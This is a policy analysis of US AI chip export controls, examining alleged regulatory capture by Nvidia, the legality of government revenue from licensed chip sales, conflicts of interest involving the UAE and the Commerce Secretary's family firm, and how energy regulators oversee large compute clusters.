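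According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter had learned of a meeting at which Jensen Huang, two other Nvidia executives, Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed an investigation of Alice Huang in Singapore. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He then spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement officials responsible. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to give out information about an open investigation.

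By this account, a company asked its regulator about an investigation of one of its largest customers, the head of the agency let it ask, and the staff refused to answer. That falls short of capture. The events that followed matter more, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cites unnamed people who said that in the following weeks BIS restricted its investigators and made them send every request to Nvidia through Kessler. A BIS spokesperson disputed the wider picture of mismanagement and said that controlling the flow of information is normal in national security work.

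The official and unofficial accounts also disagree about when Justice took over the case. The two departments say Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June visit. The New York Times reported that Commerce handed the case over in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had made contact, as Lau and colleagues relate. Bloomberg places Teter's call in late summer, so the call could have caused the transfer if Justice took over in the autumn, but not if it did so in June or July. The government could resolve the disagreement by publishing the date of the transfer.

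Accounts also differ on when Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. The two departments say June 2025, but Teter told the committee he ordered a block in October. Nvidia later blocked companies in Alice Huang's network, and Teter indicated that it may not have told the manufacturers that build servers with its chips about that block. McGuire reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers after June.

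On 15 November, Megaspeed called its business legitimate and lawful and said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company.

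### The investigations that stopped

The most serious allegation involves many companies besides Megaspeed. One person familiar with the Commerce Department told CBS News that the department "macheted down" "50 or 60 investigations" of third-party companies and Nvidia chips after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. A former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Another source claimed that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day.

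If this is true, it comes close to meeting the whole test. There is little doubt about what the public interest requires, because even people who favour selling chips to China don't defend smuggling them. Dropping dozens of sound cases would clearly shift enforcement away from that interest, and if the cases stopped because of the meetings, the industry caused the shift.

But all of it comes from four people who would not give their names because they feared retaliation, and only one of them is the source for the number of investigations and the link to the meetings. People who worked in the department are well placed to know what happened, but they may also resent the managers who overruled them. A manager may also have decent reasons to close a case that an investigator thinks is strong. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely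 false".

Outsiders can check one part of the story. The sources say frustrated investigators began taking their leads to the FBI, and they name Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, as a case that began with export enforcement officers. The Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which he denies. Laffont and Tirole's model predicts this kind of outcome when a second agency can act on the same facts, which also limits how much protection anyone could have bought at Commerce. But the prosecution doesn't show why the investigators went elsewhere, and agencies often share large criminal cases.

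After Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Kessler of helping Nvidia evade the controls, the Commerce Department replied that export penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. It also said that authorities had charged more than 300 people, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026). Most of this enforcement doesn't involve AI chips. For semiconductor smuggling, the joint statement lists 17 defendants in six investigations under the present administration.

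The six investigations that led to charges make a complete halt unlikely but are consistent with a selective one, since the Justice Department brings criminal charges and the complaint concerns how Commerce handled its own cases. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites an Epoch AI estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. That scale doesn't settle the question either, because the period includes a full year before Lutnick took office, and much of the smuggling must therefore have other causes.

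### Thirteen months without a listing

Public records show a gap in additions to the Entity List, but reports disagree about its length. CBS News checked the Federal Register and found that BIS had last added organisations on 9 October 2025, about thirteen and a half months before it listed Megaspeed. A later CBS News report, citing its sources, gives 18 months, which cannot be right if BIS listed 29 organisations in October 2025. CBS News may have mixed up two figures, because a former official had told it that this was the first year without additions in 18 years.

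So the list did stop growing for an exceptionally long time, which helped companies that sell to suspected smugglers. The reason it stopped is less clear, and there are three possible explanations other than regulatory capture.

Lost staff could explain some of the department's slowness. Former officials describe an "exodus" of up to 50 skilled people over 18 months. Two of the most experienced, Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese, left soon after Lutnick took over. Albanese now works at the law firm Akin Gump, but by all accounts the department let her go, so her move hardly fits the revolving door that capture theory describes. By November 2026 the top career posts for licensing and enforcement were both empty. Still, the department approved more than 879,000 chips for China in about five months, and former staff say they had companies ready to list and could not get a decision. One said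 Kessler insisted that even minor matters go through him.

The Megaspeed criminal case is another possible reason Commerce stopped listing companies. The Business Times' *Who watches over Nvidia's chips?* reports that Commerce paused its own investigation at the Justice Department's request, and notes that a listing can alert the target of a criminal case. That concern is normal but explains little here, because Megaspeed already knew about the investigation: BIS agents had interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. Commerce then listed the company in November 2026, while the criminal investigation was still open. A request about one company is also no reason to stop listing all the others.

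Trade diplomacy explains the gap in Entity List additions better than Nvidia's influence does. The gap began shortly before the truce with China under which BIS also suspended its Affiliates Rule. According to Axios reporting in the same Business Times article, Lutnick warned colleagues that a crackdown on suspected chip diversion would start a trade war. The Entity List also covers suppliers of drones, aircraft parts and much else, and Nvidia gains nothing when BIS leaves an arms dealer off it. If Nvidia had caused the gap, one would expect BIS to leave out Nvidia's customers and keep listing others. A government trying not to provoke Beijing would stop all or nearly all listings, and BIS made none.

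That would make the gap the president's policy, and Lutnick has said repeatedly that he follows the White House on China. But Axios also reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion at least three times, with the support of the secretaries of state, treasury and defence and the US Trade Representative. If so, Commerce was holding back action that the president had authorised. Commerce denies a related story that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick in the Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list and Lutnick said he didn't know. The report of the three approvals relies on unnamed sources, as do the allegations it would support.

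The gap therefore passes the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since policy moved in a direction that suited the industry. It does poorly on the third because little public evidence, apart from the timing, links the freeze on listings to anything Nvidia did.

### Selling the H200

The link to Nvidia is much easier to see in the H200 decision. BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026, after Nvidia had openly and repeatedly asked for access to China. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. Late in 2025 Huang met the president, and the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first in line for chips, was dropped from the annual defence bill. Weeks later the administration cleared the H200, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate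 to lock in export controls*. BIS staff learned of the change from the newspapers, and one former official told CBS News it was "pretty clear" that Trump and Huang had made the decision between them.

Regulatory capture is possible even if this was the president's policy. Wei and colleagues count White House offices among the policymakers an industry can influence, and a company that persuades the president does not need to persuade his agency. If there was capture over the H200, it was at the White House rather than at BIS, which may be following its instructions perfectly.

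The accusation of capture also implies that the decision was against the public interest, which is harder to show. Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow and improve until it competes with American companies everywhere, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Others reply that the chips will help China's military and its AI companies now, which matters more than market share later. Each view has supporters with no stake in Nvidia.

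China's conduct partly supports Huang's argument. In August 2026, Nvidia told US regulators that the Chinese government was restricting purchases of the H200, as HeadTopics notes. Beijing would have little reason to do that unless it thought American chips would hurt its own chipmakers. But if Beijing blocks the sales, they can't create the dependence that is supposed to justify them.

Teter also gave the House committee new and specific testimony about the conditions attached to the sales. He said that around early 2026 Kessler sent him the proposed national security conditions for H200 exports. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, to help Kessler. The companies suggested edits, which Teter combined into a single position. He then joined a call with several government agencies, at Kessler's request, to present it.

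This is an unusually clear case of information dependence. The conditions were supposed to restrain the Chinese buyers, and BIS relied on the seller to find out what those buyers would accept. Asking can be sensible, because a condition that no customer will sign achieves nothing if the aim is to permit sales. But most agencies would have published a draft and let Alibaba comment under its own name, so critics could read the comment and reply. BIS is exempt from the requirement to publish a draft for comment, and the exchange stayed private until Congress asked about it.

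The heading of the committee's summary claims that Chinese military companies helped to write the conditions, which is more than the evidence shows. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that it was not clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits, and the committee's chairman is one of Kessler's fiercest critics. Comparing the draft with the final conditions would show whether the policy changed.

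The November 2026 rule on rented chips is evidence against any sweeping claim that Nvidia controlled American policy. It restricted Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia, and it came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. But it came late. The day before BIS announced it, Senator Maria Cantwell complained in a letter that Commerce had left the rental route open despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk. By then, the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive was front-page news.

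### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and US agencies have not reached a firm conclusion. On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reversed that decision, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, as Lau and colleagues report. Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November.

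Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once the share price had started to fall, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump also called Huang twice after the resignation, which Huang says was to ask about his family, and that Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the board.

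It is very unusual for a president to help choose the head of a company whose exports his government licenses. But the episode is not evidence of capture, because the government influenced the company rather than the other way around. It does show how close the two had become, which makes personal and cultural influence on the government more plausible. Kessler also seems to have valued a connection to Huang. People familiar with his plans told Bloomberg that he considered inviting Huang to speak at BIS's annual conference and boasted that he could get him. BIS said it had not invited any speakers yet.

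Huang now owes his job partly to the president, so the dependence may be mutual. He told senators he did not believe Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

### What the December hearings added

Jensen Huang answered questions for nearly twelve hours on 1 December, behind closed doors and under oath. Teter followed the next day, and on 3 December Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee. The clearest gain was his admission to senators that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He also said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, McGuire reports. In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed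 Interview* (2026).

While BIS was deciding how hard to pursue smuggling, Nvidia, which knew the most about the chips, was publicly denying that there was a problem. BIS had its own investigators and didn't have to believe Nvidia, but officials who wanted to go easy on the company could cite its denial.

The hearings also made it less clear who at Nvidia was responsible for obeying the export rules. Huang repeatedly named Teter. But *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, Teter said that "it really wasn't him". Teter told the committee that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. McGuire sees this as at least "a massive compliance failure" and as a warning against leaving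 enforcement to private companies.

Nvidia maintains that it complied with the law. Huang testified that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes him conceding that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". The company has created new oversight posts and developed software that helps locate its chips. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The absence of such evidence has little bearing on regulatory capture, which usually involves legal lobbying.

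The 253-page record of Huang's House interview contains 138 replies of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", by the committees' count reported in EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why the sales had stopped. Huang also disclosed that the White House had sent him a memo with guidance on his testimony, including a reminder to be "thoughtful". The public accounts of the three sessions do not confirm that Commerce closed 50 or 60 cases, or that it closed any case because Nvidia asked.

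So no single decision yet meets every part of the test on the public evidence. Policy on the H200 clearly moved in Nvidia's favour after Nvidia pushed for the change, but reasonable people disagree about whether the change was bad for the country. On enforcement, almost everyone agrees on what the public interest required, but the evidence that Nvidia caused the failures comes from anonymous sources. I think Nvidia had exceptional access and Commerce neglected enforcement. The two are probably connected in some cases, but no connection has been proven.

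Documents could prove or disprove the anonymous sources' account. BIS must have files showing when each investigation opened and closed, who signed the decision and why, and officials' calendars would show when they met Nvidia. If the closures cluster after the meetings and the recorded reasons are thin, the sources are probably right. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and Meeks plans further public hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

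## When the government that licenses chips profits from their sale

The US government cleared the H200 for sale to China and arranged to take a quarter of the proceeds. Officials may lean towards approving a sale for the money even if no company lobbies them, which makes this a different problem from regulatory capture. The money can go to the Treasury, as it does with the charge on chips bound for China. The government can also own part of a company it regulates, and in August 2025 it agreed to buy part of Intel. Officials or their families can also profit privately, as Democrats in Congress suspect in the case of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

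### A charge on chips for China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and of a comparable AMD chip. In July it announced that sales could resume, but it held back the licences. On 6 August Jensen Huang agreed with President Trump that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from these sales, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later, according to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. AMD accepted the same terms. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025).

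The 15% share remained an informal understanding. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving it but had published no regulation, and that the company had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences. In the filing, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia also warned that such a request might expose it to lawsuits.

For the H200, the administration wanted more money and set up a more formal way to collect it. Representative Gregory Meeks says Trump first demanded half of Nvidia's profits from the sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. According to Meeks, Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter testified that he had warned there was no lawful way to hand over a share of profits, and the administration then devised an import duty instead. Meeks opposes the deal and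 was summarising closed-door testimony, but the design of the duty fits his account.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January 2026 licensing rule requires the chips to be tested in the United States before Nvidia can ship them to China. In the same week, Trump put a 25% duty on importing them. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security.

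Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the duty applies only to chips within two narrow ranges. The first covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The second covers chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100, which includes AMD's MI325X. The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but is not covered because its memory is slower. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies are exempt, and the Commerce Secretary can add exemptions.

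### Whether the charge is legal

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." ECRA also forbids any fee in connection with an application for an export licence. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the 25% duty violates both. Dong considers the duty a licence fee that the government collects at customs instead of at the licensing office. Dong adds that a charge meant to raise revenue is a tax, which only Congress can authorise.

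The government can reply that it is taxing an import, and that Section 232 allows duties. The Supreme Court confirmed this in February 2026, when it ruled that the law on economic emergencies does not allow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) adds two points in the government's favour. A company could avoid the duty by making its China-bound chips in the United States, and the duty might also apply to some chips imported for American use. Mayer Brown's account slightly strengthens the second point, because the exemption for American data centres covers only those with more than 100 megawatts of new load, and chips that pass through the United States on their way to countries other than China are also subject to the duty.

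But these cases look marginal. The Supreme Court has held that a general tax may fall on exporters along with everyone else, but that goods may not be taxed "because of their intended exportation." The chips enter the United States only because the government requires them to be tested there before they go to China. The charge also doesn't look like a fee for the testing, since it rises with the value of the chips and an independent laboratory does the testing. Dong's argument seems stronger, though the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain and had found no court decision interpreting ECRA's ban on fees.

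Finding a plaintiff to challenge the duty is difficult. Nvidia and AMD pay it, but if they won, the government could refuse their licences. A plaintiff must show an injury that a ruling would remedy. Dong's candidates include Chinese chipmakers facing new competition, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, AI labs whose Chinese rivals get better chips, and American buyers whose orders arrive late. The Export Control Reform Act shields most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's decisions from judicial review, but courts can still intervene when an agency violates a clear and specific prohibition, and Dong thinks the ban on fees qualifies.

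All of these parties are harmed by the licences rather than by the charge, so they would be no better off if a court struck down the charge and left the licences in place. Dong answers that Trump's statements suggest he would not have granted the licences without the money, so the licences would end if the charge did. That is plausible, but a judge would have to predict what the president would do.

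American states have a different complaint, because the charge itself costs them tax revenue. Each state taxes a share of Nvidia's income based on the share of its sales made there. If Nvidia absorbed $100 million of duty and made a tenth of its sales in California, where the corporate tax rate is 8.84%, the state would lose about $884,000. This injury doesn't depend on stopping the sales. But if the government responded to a defeat by withdrawing the licences, California would also lose the tax on income from those sales.

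Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments. They asked for access to company records but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. In November, Representative Richard Neal and Senator Ron Wyden told the Commerce Department to preserve its records of the deal, according to Mint's *US Democrats probe Nvidia’s China chip sales deal with Trump admin*.

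### What a quarter of the sales is worth

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A 25% duty on those sales would bring in $600 million. The true figure is probably lower because the value declared at customs may be less than the sale price. The sales total also covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, some of which may not owe the duty, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

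The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $600 million would cover 45 minutes of spending. Even if Nvidia won the whole $50 billion market that Huang saw in China in 2025, the duty would yield $12.5 billion a year, less than 0.3% of federal revenue. No treasury would knowingly take a serious security risk for that amount. BIS doesn't keep the money, so its staff gain nothing by approving more licences.

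The sum could still matter to a president who wants a deal to announce. Trump described the 15% as the result of his own bargaining, and his press secretary called the arrangement creative and said it might extend to other companies (Jacobs, *White House says chip revenue deals could extend beyond Nvidia and AMD*). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected to a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses" (Semafor, *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips*, 2025).

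The administration argues that the sales are good policy even without the revenue. Officials said the H20 posed minimal risk because it was already widely available in China. Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, shared Huang's view that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and linked the decision to talks on Chinese rare earth metals. Kessler said that controlled sales of the far more powerful H200 would strengthen the American technology industry.

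Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue* that if the H20 is dangerous, the government shouldn't let Nvidia sell it, and if it is safe, there is no reason for the charge. This argument is slightly too simple, because risks come in degrees and governments often tax activities that do some harm. But such a tax would be based on an estimate of the harm, and nobody in the administration has described the 15% or the 25% that way.

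The administration decided in principle in July to allow the H20 sales, weeks before Huang agreed to pay, so the money was probably not the original reason. But it issued the licences only after he agreed. By Trump's own account, payment was a condition of approval, so the money is hard to dismiss as incidental.

The Treasury Department later pushed for the November 2026 rule on rented chips, even though it receives the duty. This is weaker evidence than it might seem that revenue doesn't distort decisions. Chips that go directly from Taiwan to data centres in Malaysia never enter the United States and incur no duty, so restricting them cost the Treasury little.

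### The government as a shareholder in Intel

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares, about 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel said most of the $8.9 billion total came from grants it had already been promised under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government wanted taxpayers to share in any recovery they helped pay for.

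The shares give the government few rights to control Intel. It has no board seat and no special access to information, and it promised to vote with the board except in limited circumstances. It also received a five-year option to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business. This discourages Intel from selling its factories.

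These terms make it hard for the government to run Intel, but they don't reduce its financial interest in the company. Each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds $433 million to the value of the government's stake, about as much as the 25% duty would raise on $1.7 billion of chip sales. The Commerce Department, which signed the share agreement, also licenses exports by Intel and its competitors. It could help Intel without a board seat by approving Intel's licences faster than AMD's.

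The import duty could help Intel too. Chips made in the United States would avoid it, so designers who want to sell to China have a reason to use American factories, and Intel owns several. TSMC's factories in Arizona would benefit in the same way, so the duty does not single Intel out. But export licences are mostly confidential, so a competitor would struggle to find out whether it was getting worse treatment.

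### The United Arab Emirates and World Liberty Financial

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, the country's main AI company. In January 2025 his associates bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by Trump, his sons and the sons of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. The purchase stayed private until the Wall Street Journal reported it a year later. World Liberty has since confirmed the purchase to Fortune, according to *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026).

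The dates below come mainly from two letters by Democrats in Congress, one published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and the other by House Oversight Democrats (2026). The July 2026 entry is based on *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) and EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Tahnoon's associates agree to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty, four days before Trump takes office |
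| Spring 2025 | MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund that Tahnoon also leads, invests $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, using World Liberty's digital currency |
| May 2025 | The administration agrees to let the UAE have 500,000 advanced AI chips, including 100,000 for G42 |
| November 2025 | The administration authorises the sale of 35,000 chips to G42 |
| July 2026 | BIS lets G42 buy advanced chips without licences until April 2027, and promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX |

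According to the House letter, about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, one of them 70% owned by Trump, and $31 million went to entities linked to Witkoff. Senator Elizabeth Warren puts Trump's own gain related to the deal at $263 million in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the $187 million covers only the first instalment and includes relatives.

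World Liberty says any link between the investment and the chip decisions is "100% false". The White House says Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. Such a trust can keep a president out of daily business decisions, but he still owns the assets and knows broadly what they are, so he keeps a financial interest in how the company does.

The record therefore establishes a conflict of interest, because Trump stood to gain from good relations with a man whose company needed the Trump administration's permission to buy chips. It does not establish that the administration gave permission in return for the investment, and there are other reasons it might have agreed.

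The UAE had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration, and it promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. During the Iran war in 2026, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes alongside American forces and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then asked again for easier access to chips and got a better reception, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. BIS also cites the country's help in the war in its July rule. The administration had cleared chips for a company in Saudi Arabia in November 2025, which suggests a wider policy towards the Gulf, although the Trump family has business interests there too.

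The agreement of May 2025 came months before the war began, so the war can't explain it. The war is also a better reason for relaxing controls on a whole country than for promising favourable treatment to one investment fund. Commerce staff had advised against relaxing the controls at all. Mail.ru's *Politico*, a Russian summary of Politico's reporting, describes their 2025 warnings that G42 used Huawei equipment and that China might get access to American technology. A former employee said the outcome had seemed settled in advance. Presidents may overrule such advice for diplomatic reasons, so these accounts are clearer evidence of where the pressure came from than of the motive.

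The House letter asks the Commerce Department's inspector general to find out whether the decision began at the White House, whether BIS assessed the risks beforehand, and who approved the licences. The suspicion could weaken considerably if, for instance, records showed that officials had settled the terms on security grounds without involving the White House.

G42's exemption creates another opportunity for bargaining because it ends in April 2027 unless BIS renews it or G42 and its cloud division "become" US companies. EnterpriseAM found that export control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know what would satisfy it. Commerce will decide what the condition means, which might be anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority of the company.

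### The commerce secretary's family firm

Howard Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald for decades before he joined the cabinet in February 2025, and his sons now run it. He promised to sell his interests within 90 days of his confirmation but missed the deadline by more than four months, then sold them to trusts for his children, according to the campaign group Public Citizen in Common Dreams' *Putting 'Americans at Risk,' 1-in-4 Trump Commerce Department Officials Have Glaring Conflicts*. Common Dreams' *Dems Call to Investigate Commerce Secretary Boosting AI Data Centers* reports that, in the meantime, an ethics waiver let him work on matters that could affect the firm.

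Cantor's Nvidia shares have attracted the most attention. Cantor held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. NDTV Profit's *Not Just Jensen Huang*, citing a CNBC analysis, puts the holding at just over 3.5 million shares at the end of 2024. At the share price then, about $134, those would have been worth only about $470 million, so the two figures must cover different dates or different kinds of holding. By March 2026 the holding had fallen to 1.78 million shares.

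The fall came while White House and intelligence officials were urging Lutnick to act against Megaspeed, but CNBC found no sign that his sons knew of the concerns. Cantor says it held the shares mostly to cover trades for clients and that its own position was "immaterial". If so, a lower Nvidia share price would have cost the firm little, so the shares are poor evidence of a motive.

Cantor's fees from data-centre companies are a more direct interest. In 2026 it acted as sales agent for a share offering of up to $1 billion by Bitdeer, a Singaporean firm planning a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips to serve a Chinese technology company. Swanson, Krolik and Mozur report in *Nvidia row* that Lutnick was working on rules for such data centres at the same time and favoured a milder version. They found no evidence that Cantor's business influenced him, and note that these deals are a tiny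 part of that business. The Commerce Department says he has complied with his ethics agreements. The day after the article appeared, BIS released the stricter rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written.

Lutnick's public role and his family's business also overlap in property. He reportedly pressed the UAE to build data centres in America as part of its chip deal, and Newmark, a property company in the Cantor group, arranged more than $25 billion of data-centre deals in a year. Newmark's chief executive says this work is independent of the government (Weinberger, *A case of nepotism?*, 2025). Almost any commerce secretary would encourage foreign investment in American data centres, so the policy alone is weak evidence of motive. But Lutnick's family could profit from it, and he kept his own stake until October 2025.

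### Who the ethics rules leave out

The main federal law on conflicts of interest, Section 208 of the criminal code, bars officials from taking part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. An official can comply by staying out of the decision (recusal) or selling the asset (divestment). The government can also grant a waiver if it judges the interest too small to affect the official's work.

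Section 208 does not cover the financial interests of adult children, so once Lutnick had transferred his stake, it no longer stopped him from making decisions that could enrich his sons. A separate impartiality rule can cover adult relatives, but it concerns dealings with specific parties, so it would not normally apply to a general regulation on rented chips. Ethics officials can also authorize an official to take part even when the rule applies.

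Section 208 does not bind the president or vice president. The Constitution forbids federal officeholders to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, but courts have not settled whether that covers a president's business income. Lawsuits over Trump's hotels in his first term ended in 2021 without a ruling on the question, because he had left office. World Liberty's defenders could add that Tahnoon's associates signed their contract before Trump's second term began.

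Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside government departments. In December 2025, Democrats asked the acting inspector general at Commerce to look into Lutnick's interests, and in February 2026 they asked for an investigation of the UAE chip approvals. An inspector general can demand the department's files and refer possible crimes to the Justice Department, but cannot punish anyone and has no authority over the White House, where officials may have made the decisions about the UAE. The president can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

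None of these rules covers Treasury revenue or the government's shares in Intel, because an official who raises money for the government gains nothing personally. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could legislate on how far officials may weigh revenue or ownership stakes in export decisions.

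## Who oversees clusters and training runs

When a data centre in Virginia switches on 20,000 new AI chips, no single public body is responsible for them. The electricity company knows how much power they draw, and the county knows the size of the building. Export licences don't apply because the chips haven't left the country. If the tenant trains a large enough model, it has to send documents to California and EU officials, but these describe the model rather than the cluster.

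The United States came closest to overseeing both clusters and training runs with the executive order of October 2023. Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and any cluster with a fast internal network that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, a cluster at that threshold has about 101,000 chips and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. A developer that trained on 29,000 of those chips for 100 days would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

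Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the order proof that governments can administer such reports. That is a generous reading, because BIS proposed a rule on quarterly reports in 2024 but never finalized it.

### Power and planning permission

A data centre needs approval for its site and its electricity long before a training run starts. The city or county decides whether it can be built on the site. The local utility studies whether its lines and power stations can meet the data centre's demand. A state commission approves the electricity prices and contract terms, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate high-voltage grid.

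Clusters now need so much power that several states have written special rules for them. In Texas, a 2025 law called Senate Bill 6 covers new customers of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Those that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The operator can therefore shut down some very large clusters, but only to protect the grid.

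Virginia's rules are mainly about other customers' bills. From January 2027, any customer that wants 25 megawatts or more from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, must sign a 14-year contract and pay for at least 60% of the generating capacity it reserves. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 30 will pay for 60.

Federal and state officials also disagree about who should make these rules. States had traditionally handled connections above 20 megawatts to the high-voltage grid, but in October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider taking charge of them. Two months later FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for thirteen states and Washington, DC, to write rules for data centres that connect beside a power plant.

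A project can survive one authority's refusal. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after protests about water and electricity. The developer switched to a design that uses less water and stayed outside the city limits, and Arizona's utility commission approved its power contract that December.

Energy regulators may deserve a part in AI policy because they hear about a cluster years before it opens, and a company that relies on the grid can't run one without a connection. But their legal duty is to keep the grid reliable and prices "just and reasonable", so a commission that refused power to an AI lab because of its safety record would probably lose in court. The commission's engineers also can't see what a cluster is computing, and a company that generates power from gas on its own site may need little from the grid.

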